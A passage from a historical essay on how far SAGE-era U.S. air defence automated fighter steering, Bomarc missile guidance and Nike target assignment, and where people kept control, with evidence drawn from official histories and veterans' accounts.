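The throttle limited remote control. The ground could command a new speed, but as Latta points out, nothing happened until the pilot moved the lever. The pilot also had to add or reduce power before the autopilot could hold a new altitude. A pilot who disagreed with the ground could therefore frustrate its commands without switching off the autopilot.

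F-106 pilots could choose whether to let SAGE steer the aircraft through the autopilot. The autopilot had a basic setting that only damped unwanted movements, an "assist" setting that held a heading and altitude, and a fully automatic setting that followed SAGE. In a discussion that Diamondback (2012) started among F-106 veterans, a former ground crew member recalled that very few pilots flew a whole mission on the automatic setting. He wrote that it could be smooth or could bounce the pilot's helmet off the canopy. Another participant added that the pilot could take over at any time.

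Latta did let the autopilot follow SAGE, and Odle describes pilots routinely coupling the two. These accounts come from different years and squadrons, and equipment quality varied, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the existence of the automatic mode is poor evidence of how often aircraft flew in it.

Latta's night interception from Minot, North Dakota, in about 1966 shows how a pilot could use the link and still overrule it. His autopilot was following SAGE's heading and altitude commands when the commands on his instruments changed, and he realised that the controller had paired him with a target. He pressed a button to display the target's speed, saw about Mach 0.97, and concluded that the target was a B-58, a bomber capable of twice the speed of sound.

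SAGE was positioning Latta to approach the bomber from behind. He had heard that B-58 crews waited for a fighter to commit to such a chase, then accelerated until the fighter ran out of fuel. He asked the controller more than once for an attack from the front and got no answer. So he lit the afterburner early, began his turn when he judged it right, and was already supersonic when he came out about 10 miles behind the bomber. By the time the controller told him that the target was accelerating, Latta had locked his radar onto it, and he reached firing range at close to Mach 2.

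The computer had chosen an approach that suited a slow bomber, and the controller either could not change it or did not try. The pilot recognised the problem from one number and squadron gossip. This is a single account, and it flatters the pilot who gave it. Bruce Gordon, another pilot in the same thread, tells a less self-flattering story. The SAGE computer failed during an inspection when he was about 20 miles from a low-flying target, and the controller told him to break off. Gordon instead called "Judy", went down and completed the attack with his own radar.

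### Whether the aircraft fired by itself

Several reference works describe the pilot as doing much less. The Federation of American Scientists' fact sheet *Convair F-106A "Delta Dart"* (1999) says that the MA-1 took over shortly after takeoff, locked on, fired and returned the aircraft to its base. A U.S. Air Force photograph caption describes nearly the same sequence but says only that the MA-1 "can be given control". Air & Space Forces Magazine claims only that SAGE let the F-106 fly automatically from takeoff until just before touchdown. The wording of the fact sheet and the caption is close enough to suggest a common source.

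The same claim appears on the F-106 veterans' website, where a former MA-1 technician called it "a bit of a stretch" in a thread with the site's owner, MOW (2009). The technician wrote that the pilot still had to lock on, select and arm the weapon, pull the trigger and manage the throttle. The owner then added his account of the data link to the page but left the original claim above it, so the page contradicts itself.

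An Air Force document, *Part-Task Trainer for the F-106A MA-1 Radar/Infrared Fire Control System* (Cream, 1977), supports the technician's account. It describes a simulator for teaching F-106 pilots to use the MA-1. The simulator's designers first analysed the pilot's tasks in detail, including locking the radar onto a target, choosing a weapon and delivering it. The cockpit controls include a switch that starts the lock-on, a weapon selector, a switch with "arm" and "safe" positions, and a trigger that "enables armament launch".

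The difficulty of locking on was a main reason for building the simulator. Users rated almost every separate part of the task as easy, but matching the movement of a hand control to what the pilot saw on the display was difficult. Strips of reflective foil dropped by the target, or echoes from the ground, could also draw the radar away. The simulator let students lock onto these false targets and, if they failed to notice, launch weapons at them. The Air Force would have had little reason to train pilots to lock on if the aircraft had normally done it for them. The simulator copied the F-106 of the 1970s, so a more automatic arrangement may have existed in 1959, but McMullen's record of the early MA-1 suggests it probably would not have worked.

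The word "enables" in Cream's description of the trigger leaves open who chose the moment of firing. MOW (2015), who maintained the MA-1 for eight years, explained in a later thread, *Automatic flight control system*, that in most modes the trigger was "only an OK to fire when ready". The pilot squeezed it, and the computer released the weapon when the geometry was right. In the manual mode, the weapon fired when he pulled the trigger. Black Bart (2008), another veteran, remembers in *119th FIS dart out pics* that the trigger had two stops. Holding it at the first halted the firing sequence, and pulling through to the second fired at once. The two veterans' accounts differ slightly, but Cream also lists a three-position trigger, and in every account the pilot operates it.

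The claim that the F-106 "fired by itself" thus seems to have grown from the fact that its computer usually chose the moment of release, as the F-86D's already had. The computer did so after the pilot had locked on, armed the weapon and consented. SAGE had no part in the release, because the MA-1 ignored the data link from the time the pilot locked his radar onto the target until the attack was over. A retired MA-1 technician, answering delta2477a's *Fire control system question* (2005), said that SAGE navigated the aircraft to a point from which the pilot could find the target, and the onboard computer then set the attack course.

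Using nuclear weapons required authorization from higher headquarters as well as the pilot's consent. The interceptors under Odle's control would have carried these weapons in wartime, and some members of each crew, including Odle, belonged to a release team. They learned to authenticate two messages, one that allowed nuclear-armed aircraft to take off and another that allowed the use of the weapons. The codes were in a safe with two combinations, and no one person knew both.

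### What happened without an operator

The phrase "without operator intervention" applies only to the part of an interception between the controller squeezing the trigger of the light gun and the pilot locking on or calling "Judy", and only if the pilot had coupled the autopilot. During that time the computer could detect a change in the target's course and turn the fighter to match, without anyone having to notice the change, work out a heading or say it aloud. In the terms used for human control, a person was on the loop for steering, since the pilot or the controller could interrupt it, and in the loop for choosing the target and for firing.

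The computer steered for most of the interception. In the worked example the aircraft meet nine minutes after the pairing. If the pilot first finds the bomber on his radar at 15 miles, as in one of Odle's sample calls, the computer has already been steering for seven and a half minutes, and about a minute and a half remains before they meet. He has 55 seconds, while the aircraft close from 15 miles to the six-mile limit, to decide whether he has the right aircraft, lock on and take over. The pilot still made these decisions, but he had to make them quickly and from a position that the computer had chosen. The controller, by contrast, had made his main decision before the computer began to steer, and had several minutes to change his mind.

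Controllers still picked targets by hand after computers began steering interceptors, so the popular version is also wrong to suggest that one replaced the other. The Air Force was installing data links in its F-86Ds in 1956, two years before the first direction center opened, and Odle was still starting interceptions with a light gun in what was probably the 1970s. In a single interception, the controller pointed at the target and the computer then steered the aircraft by data link. The data link replaced the controller's spoken headings and some of the pilot's work with the stick.

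The Air Force had no evident objection to going further. For the F-108, a planned long-range interceptor, engineers were designing a control system that would assess damage, reject decoys and detect which bombers carried nuclear weapons. A machine would then have done part of the work of identifying and choosing targets. McMullen reports that Air Defense Command objected in August 1958 because these features might delay the aircraft, but then accepted them because it welcomed any improvement. The F-108 was cancelled in September 1959 because of budget pressure.

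## Missiles assigned and guided by computer: Bomarc and Nike, 1958–1972

An F-106 pilot could overrule SAGE, and his aircraft fired no weapon until he had locked on and squeezed the trigger. SAGE also controlled Bomarc, the Air Force's unmanned supersonic interceptor, which carried a nuclear warhead. A direction center launched the missile and steered it by data link until it was close enough to a bomber for its own radar to guide it the rest of the way. If SAGE took people out of the engagement loop anywhere, it most likely did so with Bomarc.

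The Army's own missile, Nike, defended particular cities and bases. SAGE could pass targets to Nike batteries but did not steer the missiles, and engineers wrote a program to match targets with batteries automatically. Nike is the better test of whether a machine came to choose the target, while Bomarc is the better test of how much control people kept after a launch.

### From the launch order to the dive

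The Air Force deployed two models, Bomarc A from September 1959 and Bomarc B from 1961. Their ranges were 230 and 420 nautical miles, according to Ray's *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, an official Air Defense Command history. The missiles lay flat in concrete shelters, in groups of 28.

Earnest (1989), in *SAGE-BOMARC risks*, describes how one got off the ground. He was an engineer who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960 and helped connect Bomarc to it. His account and Ray's together give this sequence:

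1. An officer at a console assigned a missile to a target, and the direction center sent a launch command over telephone lines.
2. The missile's equipment warmed up, the shelter roof opened, and a mechanical arm raised the missile upright.
3. The center sent the first guidance commands, including the direction of launch. If a complete set arrived in time, the missile took off. If not, the launch stopped automatically.
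4. A rocket lifted the missile on preset instructions. Two ramjets, engines that work only at high speed, then drove it along at 65,000 feet or more.
5. SAGE steered it by radio until it was near the target.
6. The missile dived, found the target with its own radar and homed on it. Its equipment armed the warhead during this last phase, and a fuze set it off once the target was close enough.

Bomarc A took two minutes to launch after the order, and Bomarc B took 30 seconds. At its cruising speed of Mach 2.6, a Bomarc A would have covered its full range in about nine minutes.

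Bomarc differed most from a fighter in the last step. A controller and a fighter pilot could settle by radio whether the pilot's radar was showing the right aircraft, but a Bomarc had nobody aboard to ask. McMullen records a test flight on 27 February 1959 in which the missile's radar locked onto several things besides the target, and the missile had to be destroyed early.

The test staff later checked whether the radar could tell two aircraft apart. On 9 June 1960 they flew two target drones at different heights, with the lower one 12,000 feet ahead, and the missile correctly intercepted the leading drone. A second test two weeks later, with the drones arranged differently, failed because the missile climbed almost vertically and fell into the sea before it got near them. One success is weak evidence that the radar could tell aircraft apart, and in battle it might have had to distinguish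 a bomber from an American fighter chasing it, which is probably harder.

### Changing a missile's target

People could still intervene between launch and dive. On 27 May 1960 the staff launched a Bomarc at one drone and, when the missile was 75 miles out, tried to switch it to a second drone flying a parallel course at a lower altitude. The SAGE computer rejected the change as impossible given the positions of the missile and the new target, and the missile intercepted the first drone. In a similar attempt on 2 June, SAGE accepted the new target when the missile was 65 miles out, and the missile intercepted it at 121 miles.

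A Bomarc could not be recalled like a fighter because it had no way to land. Test staff could destroy a missile in flight and often did, for example when one headed out of the test range. It is unclear whether operational missiles carried the equipment for this.

They did have an automatic device that destroyed the missile if it came too low, usually between 7,000 and 10,000 feet, to keep a nuclear explosion away from people on the ground. The device could also stop an attack that was going well. On 24 June 1960 it destroyed a missile somewhere between 10,000 and 12,000 feet, after the missile had come within 2,000 feet of a descending drone.

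The clearest documented way to spare an aircraft after launch was to redirect the missile to another, if the geometry allowed. An officer could presumably also have steered it away from all aircraft. He had to do either before the missile began its dive, when its own radar took over. A person was therefore on the loop for most of the flight and, on the available evidence, out of the loop during the dive.

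### Who could launch one

The Air Force had also planned a conventional warhead for Bomarc but cancelled it, and every operational missile was built for the same nuclear warhead. Ordering a launch was therefore a more serious decision than sending up a fighter, which could inspect an unknown aircraft and return. A Bomarc launch order covered the decision to attack, the choice of weapon and, unless someone intervened during the flight, the use of a nuclear warhead.

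The President gave permission for that in advance. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a set of instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nuclear air defence rested on an authorization that President Eisenhower approved on 19 April 1956 and on an engagement policy from September 1952. Censors have removed the words that would show who held the authority. An arrangement like this was hard to avoid with a missile that could launch within two minutes, but it meant the President might take no part in the decision to use a particular weapon.

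At the direction center, launching a Bomarc A required a switch that only the senior director and the senior weapons director could reach. A sealed mechanical guard covered it. Under the first safety rules, they could break the seal only when the whole defence was at maximum readiness. In 1961 the Air Force also allowed them to use the switch for tests on missiles that had first been made inert. No launch was possible unless people at the missile site acted too.

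Earnest had the job of winning approval for nuclear warheads on Bomarc B. He had to persuade a government board that equipment faults were extremely unlikely to launch a missile and that "one berserk person" could not do it alone. The board accepted both points.

According to Ray, an Air Force safety survey at Langley, Virginia, concluded in January 1962 that a disturbed or disloyal person who knew the system might be able to launch a Bomarc B alone, from either the missile site or the direction center. One method was to add a track marked as hostile to certain computer tapes. Someone with access to the data could thus bypass the officers who had authority over the switches.

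The Air Force first required two people who understood the equipment to be present whenever anyone opened it, and inspectors began to control the tapes. By the end of the year, its nuclear safety group had decided that these procedures were not enough and that the circuit itself should require a deliberate act at both ends. In July 1963, Air Defense Command therefore adopted a dummy telephone plug with a red streamer at least ten inches long. The plug blocked the socket through which launch data reached the site's equipment, and the duty officer pulled it out only when the direction center properly instructed him to.

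For about eighteen months after the survey, human control over Bomarc B depended on people following rules about who could be in a room. The dummy plug was crude, but it restored a person's role in the circuit.

### Ten years of tests

The Air Force tested Bomarc for almost six years before it tried to control one with SAGE. Until then it used a simpler ground system, the GPA-35. McMullen's history describes these flights under SAGE control, among others:

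| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 1958 | Control one missile | Failed |
| 15 August 1958 | Intercept a B-17 drone | Direct hit at 78 miles |
| 24 September 1958 | Intercept a supersonic drone | Missed by 12,000 feet |
| 21 October 1958 | Guide two missiles to two drones | One direct hit; the other passed within 4 feet, but its fuze failed |
| 24 April 1959 | Launch two missiles, three hours apart | One rose 8 feet and fell back; the other dived too early |
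| 4 June 1959 | Intercept a jet drone | Direct hit at 100 miles |
| 24 June 1959 | Guide two missiles to two jet drones | Both reached their targets, but the fuzes probably failed |
| 18 May 1960 | Guide three missiles to three drones | Three interceptions |

McMullen's detailed account plainly describes the flight of 7 August as a failure, though some other accounts count it as a success. The radar returns split, so SAGE could not work out the right commands. The GPA-35 took control 153 seconds after launch, but by then the missile's receiver had malfunctioned and the missile accepted no commands. It cruised at 65,500 feet until its fuel ran out, then fell into the Atlantic about 180 miles from the launch site.

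The September miss had a simpler cause. For the last 72 seconds that SAGE was steering the missile, the computer received no information about the target, a drone flying at Mach 1.57, which covered about 20 miles in that time. SAGE left the missile too far to the right, and the missile and drone were closing so fast that the missile could not correct its course.

The October test, by contrast, was impressive. The experimental SAGE computer at Kingston, New York, kept control of two missiles launched 12 seconds apart from Cape Canaveral, Florida, and put both in position to hit. However, the targets were B-17s, Second World War bombers flying at their practical ceiling, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack with such slow aircraft.

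During 1959 the main difficulty was getting missiles to leave the ground. Boeing, the manufacturer, had expected 40 per cent of ready missiles to take off, and 40 per cent of those to complete an interception. In the Florida tests between January and October, 43.5 per cent fired and 23.5 per cent of those found the target. To get the chance that a given ready missile would do both, multiply the two:

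- Boeing's forecast: 0.40 × 0.40 = 16 per cent
- test results: 0.435 × 0.235 = 10.2 per cent

McMullen gives the second result as 10.7 per cent, which does not quite match his own factors. The 23.5 per cent is also puzzling, because his descriptions of the 20 flights include nine interceptions, or 45 per cent. The official rate may have counted only interceptions in which the fuze also worked.

Even 10.7 per cent was very poor. If each missile had an independent one-in-ten chance, an officer would have had to launch 22 for a 90 per cent chance of stopping one bomber. The Air Force nevertheless declared the first squadron, at McGuire in New Jersey, operational on 1 September 1959. Brigadier General Arthur Agan, who commanded the New York Air Defense Sector, expressed "reasonable confidence" that his sector could fire one missile from McGuire and guide it to a target. In mid-December McGuire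 still had only one missile ready.

By October 1962, after 206 test launches of both Bomarc models, the missile usually launched when an officer ordered it to, but it had only about an even chance of completing the interception. Officers more often faced a weapon that did not do what they had ordered than one that attacked when nobody wanted it to, which is what people usually fear from automatic weapons.

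### Launch preparations that nobody ordered

On 29 July 1959, test staff in Florida were counting down to the launch of three missiles. Six seconds before the launch time, two of them rose upright in their shelters. The staff cancelled the test and traced the cause to a microwave relay station at Chipley, Florida, where a faulty rectifier (a part that converts alternating current to direct current) had put noise on a test channel. The missiles' equipment had responded to the noise as if it were a command to prepare for launch. Replacing the rectifier solved the problem.

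Earnest tells a similar story about the telephone lines between each missile site and its direction center. Each site had two lines, on different routes, and a device that switched to the second if the first failed. If both failed, the device stayed connected to the second line and amplified any noise on it, which the equipment read as a stream of random ones and zeros.

His group calculated that such a stream would take, on average, a little over two minutes to imitate a launch command for one of the missiles at a site. A missile that received one would rise upright and prepare to launch, but it would stop unless a full set of guidance commands followed within a short time. The group showed that noise was extremely unlikely to produce those as well, because every extra bit that has to match doubles the average wait. Twenty extra bits would lengthen the wait from two minutes to about four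 years.

Earnest wrote this up as "Inadvertent erection of the IM-99A", using Bomarc A's official designation. A couple of weeks later, he recalls, both lines failed at a Bomarc site in Maryland, near Washington, and a missile tilted upright, began its launch sequence and then stopped. He then chaired a committee that fixed the fault by making the equipment disconnect when both lines were bad.

No operational Bomarc site stood in Maryland. The eight American sites were in New Jersey, New York (two), Massachusetts, Maine, Virginia, Michigan and Minnesota. The nearest to Washington was Langley, more than 100 miles away, and it opened only in October 1960, around the time Earnest left the project. He was writing thirty years later and may have misplaced the Florida incident, which also involved line noise and happened while he was working on SAGE. But the Florida incident involved two missiles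 rather than one, a fault at a relay station rather than two dead lines, and a test range rather than an operational site. Or he may have remembered a real event at another site that the official histories leave out. Either way, the Florida incident confirms his main point that a noisy line could make a Bomarc prepare for launch.

Earnest also describes a second fault, which his colleagues found by reviewing the design. Boeing's test mode sent a missile artificial launch commands while preventing it from launching. If a technician switched back to normal operation without first resetting each missile he had tested, all of them would have risen upright and launched at once. Boeing changed the design soon after hearing about the fault.

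Operational missiles with nuclear warheads also rose to the upright position without a command. Ray dates four such events to 1960 and another to July 1961, mostly because water or corrosion had short-circuited electrical connections. None of the missiles took off. Ray counts 133 Bomarc mishaps between 1960 and 1963, most of them minor. Equipment failures caused 88 and people caused 45. The worst was a fire at McGuire on 7 June 1960 that destroyed a missile and its warhead after a helium tank burst, but there was no nuclear explosion.

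These incidents suggest that the most important safeguard was the requirement for several separate commands, which worked automatically. Officers could refuse to order a launch, but one caused by a corroded plug would not have needed their order, and they would have had little time to stop it.

### Nike and the matching of targets to batteries

Each Nike battery guided its own missiles. One radar tracked the target and another tracked the missile, and a computer at the battery compared the two tracks and radioed commands to the missile. The first model, Nike Ajax, had a range of about 28 miles. A battery could engage only one aircraft at a time, according to *nike missile launch sites*, a page on thuleab.dk, a site about the American air base at Thule in Greenland.

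The batteries around a city therefore had to divide a raid among themselves. Suppose battery A can reach either of two bombers and battery B can reach only the first. If A fires at the first bomber because it is closer, B has nothing left within range and the second gets through. A should fire at the second and leave the first to B. A person can see this at a glance with two bombers, but ten batteries and ten bombers can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, and the bombers keep moving.

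From 1957 the Army used Missile Master, a computerised command post that sent digital messages to the Nike batteries instead of voice messages. The Army tested it at Fort Meade, Maryland. The Federation of American Scientists credits the system with letting one area commander use all his batteries against up to 24 targets. Missile Master showed him the tracks and transmitted his orders.

SAGE's designers took automation further with Automatic Target and Battery Evaluation (ATABE), a program to work out which battery should fire at which track. Trials ran from 1959 to 1961. It is unclear whether ATABE ever assigned targets to live missiles in regular service, or whether an officer would have had to approve each assignment.

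The Army and the Air Force disagreed about who should make the choice. The Air Force wanted officers at the direction center to make it, since they could see the whole sector and knew where their own fighters were. The fighters' positions mattered because a Nike battery firing at long range could easily hit an American interceptor. The Army wanted SAGE to supply information and leave the choice to Army commanders, who knew which batteries were loaded and which radars were working.

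Competition for money intensified the argument between the services. Earnest believed that SAGE was meant partly to counter Nike as a political rival. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows Defense Secretary Neil McElroy raising "the issue of the BOMARC and NIKE–HERCULES" with Eisenhower. Nike-Hercules was the Army's larger, nuclear-capable model. McElroy also mentioned that his department would buy no fighter aircraft in the 1960 budget year. Both services therefore had reason to claim as much of the engagement as they could, which may have influenced their arguments about who was best placed to choose a target.

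According to FAS's *Strategic Air Defense*, SAGE centers could order Nike batteries, as well as fighters and Bomarcs, to engage bombers. That is compatible with Missile Master if SAGE ordered an attack on a bomber and the Army commander picked the battery. In both services' versions an officer held the authority, but they disagreed about which officer.

Whether automation reached the selection of targets here depends on what selection means. ATABE took over the pairing of bombers with batteries, at least in trials, while identification staff and the officers above them still decided whether a track was hostile. The line between pairing and deciding what to attack is less clear in a large raid. If there are more bombers than batteries, the pairing program also determines which bombers nobody shoots at, and so which cities are most exposed. Someone had to write the rule for that in advance.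 This is closer to selecting targets than anything the SAGE computer did for fighters, where a controller pointed the light gun at each bomber.

The program also needed good tracks. Earnest thought that jamming in a real attack would have hidden the bombers' distances from the radars and defeated SAGE's automatic tracking, leaving ATABE with little usable data. Jamming also caused trouble for the Nike batteries' own radars. In Thelen's *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of veterans' letters, Joe Romito, who served with the Nike brigade in San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, recalls annual exercises in which American bombers jammed as hard as they could. He remembers the batteries typically stopping at most a third of the attackers.

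The Army and the Air Force also had to plan for losing the computers. According to *Missile Master*, an encyclopedia article on the system, a Nike battery that survived a nuclear strike could launch without instructions from its command post. Its crew would then have chosen targets using their own radars. Losing the automatic system would therefore have left more of the decision to people, but to people who could see much less.

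Bomarc had no such fallback at first. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning 1958* describes a plan from 1960 for carrying on after an attack had destroyed the direction centers. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, could have controlled fighters from nine smaller centers and Nikes through Missile Master, but it was still looking for a way to control Bomarc.

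## What became of SAGE's automation, 1961–1988

SAGE was complete in December 1961, when the last American direction center opened at Sioux City, Iowa. By then the Air Force was planning how to carry on without it, because planners expected missiles to destroy the centers early in a war. A large exercise that October had also given them reason to doubt how many bombers SAGE would stop even if the centers survived.

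### What Sky Shield measured

NORAD held three exercises called Sky Shield between 1960 and 1962. American bombers simulated a Soviet attack, and the authorities grounded almost all civil aircraft in the United States and Canada so that the bombers could jam radars freely. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes the first two exercises in the most detail. On 10 September 1960, about 360 interceptors faced 310 bombers. The second exercise, on 14 October 1961, lasted 12 hours and involved 50 percent more fighter flights. At the McGuire direction center, the computer tracked up to 400 aircraft at once. Operators used a light gun to mark each new blip as pending. Once the track matched a flight plan, the mark changed to F for friendly or K for "faker", an aircraft playing the enemy.

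NORAD refused to publish a score. The claim that SAGE would have stopped about a quarter of the bombers comes from NORAD's report, which stayed secret until 1997, when the government declassified most of the results. Smithsonian magazine reports that no more than a quarter would have been intercepted. *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, published by the 142nd Wing, an Air National Guard unit that took part, says the defenders "intercepted and defeated" about 25 per cent in the second exercise. The Wing's account therefore gives an estimate rather than an upper limit, and counts the bombers as defeated, not only intercepted.

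Most of the failures came before fighters got near the bombers. Nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection, and 40 per cent of the flights that radar detected then evaded tracking by changing formation or height. If that second figure also holds for the low-altitude flights, the defence kept track of only about 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of them, so even perfect fighters could have intercepted few more than the reported quarter.

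The scientists at MIT had estimated that such a system could destroy 60 or 70 per cent of the attackers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Thin Aluminum Line*. NORAD believed in the early 1960s that the Soviet Union could send about 200 bombers over North America on two-way missions. At the rate the scientists estimated, 60 to 80 of them would have got through, compared with at least 150 at the Sky Shield rate.

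The exercise was an imperfect simulation of war. General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, said that many of the results had been distorted by safety restrictions and by the absence of simulated nuclear explosions, which would have damaged the defence. Some bomber crews flew lower than their orders allowed, which made them harder to find, although NORAD accepted that a real enemy would fly lower still. Johnson (2025) argues in *Operation Sky Shield* that the exercises also exposed weaknesses in American bombing tactics, which still relied on high-altitude formations. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, changed to single aircraft at low altitude, where SAGE was weakest. The defence might therefore have done worse if the exercise had been repeated a few years later.

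### The argument over jamming

Bombers could hide from radar by dropping chaff (clouds of metal-coated strips that return false echoes) or by transmitting radio noise on the radar's frequency. In Sky Shield, chaff did the most harm. Operators had to go back to tracking by hand, and the bombers stayed hidden until they were well inside the bomb release line.

NORAD also ran a more controlled series of tests called Deep River in 1961 and 1962. The Strategic Air Command flew 12 missions of 30 to 40 aircraft each against one region. NORAD summarised the results in a secret paper on jamming, which covers the tracking of a moderate-sized force at high altitude:

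| What the bombers did | Effect on SAGE's tracking |
|---|---|
| No jamming | Practically 100 per cent effective |
| Moderate chaff, with jammers on single frequencies or sweeping across several | Slightly impaired, mainly by the chaff |
| Jammers covering a wide band of frequencies at once | Seriously impaired |
| Either kind of jamming, with sophisticated manoeuvres | Further degraded |

Chaff hurt SAGE much less in these tests than in Sky Shield, probably because there were fewer bombers and they flew high. The wide-band jammers were a more serious problem. A radar can avoid noise on one frequency by switching to another, but not if the noise covers every frequency it can use. NORAD expected each Soviet heavy bomber to carry 3,000 pounds of jamming equipment.

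Les Earnest, an engineer who had worked on Bomarc, became SAGE's harshest critic. In a public lecture, *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), he said that jamming would "kill the system in an instant". In his first week at Lincoln Laboratory he had asked a radar specialist what SAGE would do if the enemy jammed it, and the answer was "we shut down". Twenty years later, in an interview for *Cold War Radar System a Trillion-Dollar Fraud* (Jay, 2018), he said that SAGE had never worked at all. The trillion-dollar figure in the headline is certainly too high. Paul Edwards, a historian who spoke at the same 1998 lecture, put the cost at 4 to 12 billion dollars in the money of about 1960, or roughly 20 to 60 billion in 1998 dollars.

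Ed Thelen, who collected the SAGE veterans' stories, complained that Earnest was never specific, and tried to supply the missing argument in *Effectiveness Controversy*. He reasoned that a trained person looking at a radar screen can often pick out an aircraft among false echoes, but the automatic equipment that sent SAGE its reports from the radar sites could not. If he was right, automation had made the defence easier to jam.

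That is plausible, but the manual system had failed the same test. In October 1956 and January 1957, before any SAGE center opened, American bombers with new jammers flew through the air defences and completely jammed the radars. Interceptions under close control from the ground almost ceased. Only a year or two earlier, radar operators had held a slim advantage because they could change frequency as fast as an airborne jammer could follow, but they lost it when the jammers improved. Human skill evidently helped against weak jamming but much less against strong jamming, and automatic equipment probably did worse than people against jamming of intermediate strength.

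John Wright was a countermeasures officer at the Sault Ste. Marie and Duluth direction centers in the early 1960s. In *Jamming comments*, Wright (2015) agrees with Earnest that a real attack would have blinded SAGE's main early radar, and thinks the Soviet bombers "would have trashed us". Later radars that worked on several frequencies were better. But the people who could fight the jamming sat at the radar sites, which had the necessary displays and controls, and they had poor communication with the officers running the air battle at the direction center. Wright could tell the weapons director little more than how bad the jamming was. He still expected the defence to shoot down a significant number of bombers.

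As Wright was leaving, the Air Force was preparing to use the bombers' jamming to find them. A radar that cannot measure the distance to a jammer can still measure its direction, so lines drawn from two radars cross at the jammer. With *n* jammers, each radar draws *n* lines, and these can cross at up to *n* × *n* points, of which only *n* are aircraft. Two bombers can therefore produce up to two false positions, and 25 can produce up to 600. Wright thought a modern laptop could eliminate the false ones by looking for positions that moved at impossible speeds, but he never saw the Air Force's method working at Duluth.

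Earnest was therefore wrong to say that SAGE never worked, since it tracked bombers almost perfectly when nobody interfered. His criticism is much stronger as a forecast of how SAGE would have performed in a war, because Soviet crews would have interfered as much as they could.

### When people took over

The accounts describe particular occasions when operators had to help or replace the computer, so we cannot work out from them how often this happened. Chaff was one cause. Wright remembers an exercise in which the jet stream caught a cloud of it north of the Canadian border and "very nearly shut us down". Overload was another cause. The program normally did all its work in a repeating cycle, and a former engineer recalls in *Stories about SAGE* that the center would begin discarding data when the cycle lengthened to 15 seconds. Staff prevented this by limiting the data they let in.

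Operators could correct the machine when they had time, as a false track at Duluth shows. One night a new radar reported an unknown aircraft coming from the north. The technician on duty noticed that it was always exactly as far from the radar as an airliner approaching from the north-west, and guessed that it was the airliner's reflection. Wright asked the site to point its height-finding radar at the unknown, and it found nothing. He told the senior director that the track was false, but the report still went up to NORAD, and two fighters flew out and found no aircraft. A metal building beside the radar had caused the reflection. "We could always intervene," Wright wrote, even if that meant shutting something down. In this case a sergeant had only one track to think about and could check the computer against a second radar and his own reasoning. If jamming had covered the screen, he would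 not have had a clean second radar or enough time to check.

Later exercises also gave crews little practice at taking over. Odle wrote in his memoir that his side had reportedly stopped 99 per cent of the attackers in one mock battle at Duluth. In a 2003 comment in *Stories about SAGE*, which dates his service there to 1975–76 and 1978, he had complained that the bombers always came in high and slow through the middle of the radar coverage and avoided the gaps. He called the scores "a sham", so they can't be compared with the Sky Shield results to show that SAGE had improved.

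### Why the money stopped

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957, nine months before the first direction center opened. A country that could launch a satellite could soon build an intercontinental missile, which SAGE could neither detect nor stop. The direction centers were also large, conspicuous concrete buildings. McMullen writes in his history of the command's planning that a handful of missiles could have crippled the defence against bombers.

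Earnest blamed Air Defense Command for making this worse. He said it had put many centers on Strategic Air Command bases because those had the best officers' clubs, which meant that an attack on the bombers would also destroy the centers. Frank Mertely, one of the planners who began preparing for SAGE's installation in 1954, disputed this in *Stories about SAGE*. He wrote that his group's first priority had been to avoid major targets, and that the bombers moved onto some of the same bases a few years later. Mertely was better placed to know why the sites were chosen, but he accepted that the centers had ended up more exposed.

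The Air Force first proposed putting the next generation of SAGE underground. In 1958 IBM offered a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes, was much smaller and was said to be seven times as fast. By June 1959 the plan was for ten buried centers, each able to take over the air battle from any direction centers that were lost. An early version of the plan would have added $272 million to a $2.2 billion program. The Department of Defense cut the number of centers to seven, and in March 1960 the Air Force cancelled them all for reasons unrelated to human control, citing a shortage of money and more urgent needs.

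The replacement was less automated than SAGE. In May 1961 the Pentagon's engineering staff recommended keeping SAGE only for the period before a battle and spending the money on a backup that might survive one. By December 1962 the Air Force had a manual network operating at radar stations away from the most likely targets. It had refused to supply automatic data links for the control centers in an earlier version of this plan, so fighter pilots would presumably have gone back to following spoken headings when a nuclear war began. The network stopped at the Canadian border because Canada had not yet agreed to take part.

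The Air Force planned to install a second, computerised version of the backup at 34 stations between 1963 and 1965. Each computer would follow 40 tracks, direct 10 interceptors at once and send data-link commands to both fighters and Bomarcs. Within about five years, the Air Force had gone from an automatic system to a manual fallback and then to plans for a smaller automatic system. It paid for this partly by buying fewer of the new radars that were meant to resist jamming.

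American air defence had almost 1,500 interceptors in its heyday, according to Air Force Magazine's *The Rise of Air Defense* (1999), but NORAD records that in 1960 the Air Force also had to cut its planned fighter force and settle for modernising its existing fighters. The last Bomarc squadrons closed in 1972. SAGE's last vacuum-tube computers ran until 1983, according to Edwards, and the Air National Guard flew its last F-106s on air defence duty in 1988.

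### Back to voice

By the mid-1960s the data link had become good enough that some pilots hardly needed the radio. One F-102 pilot recalled in *Stories about SAGE* that he hated the first version, which sent him 6 to 8 miles wide of his turns because the programmers had forgotten to allow for the aircraft's turning radius. He came to love its replacement because the radio was quiet. An observer in 1965 could reasonably have expected the next generation of fighters to depend even more on the ground computer.

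The air defences that followed SAGE relied less on computers to steer fighters. The Joint Surveillance System, which replaced SAGE in the early 1980s, shared radars with the civil aviation authorities and sent their data to a small number of regional centers. Its computers still tracked aircraft and helped controllers plan interceptions, but controllers directed the fighters mainly by voice. The F-15 joined the home defence force in the early 1980s and the F-16 later in the decade. Neither was designed to let a ground computer steer it through the autopilot. From the 1990s the Air Force widely fitted such fighters with data links, but these mostly gave pilots a shared picture of the battle and left the steering to them.

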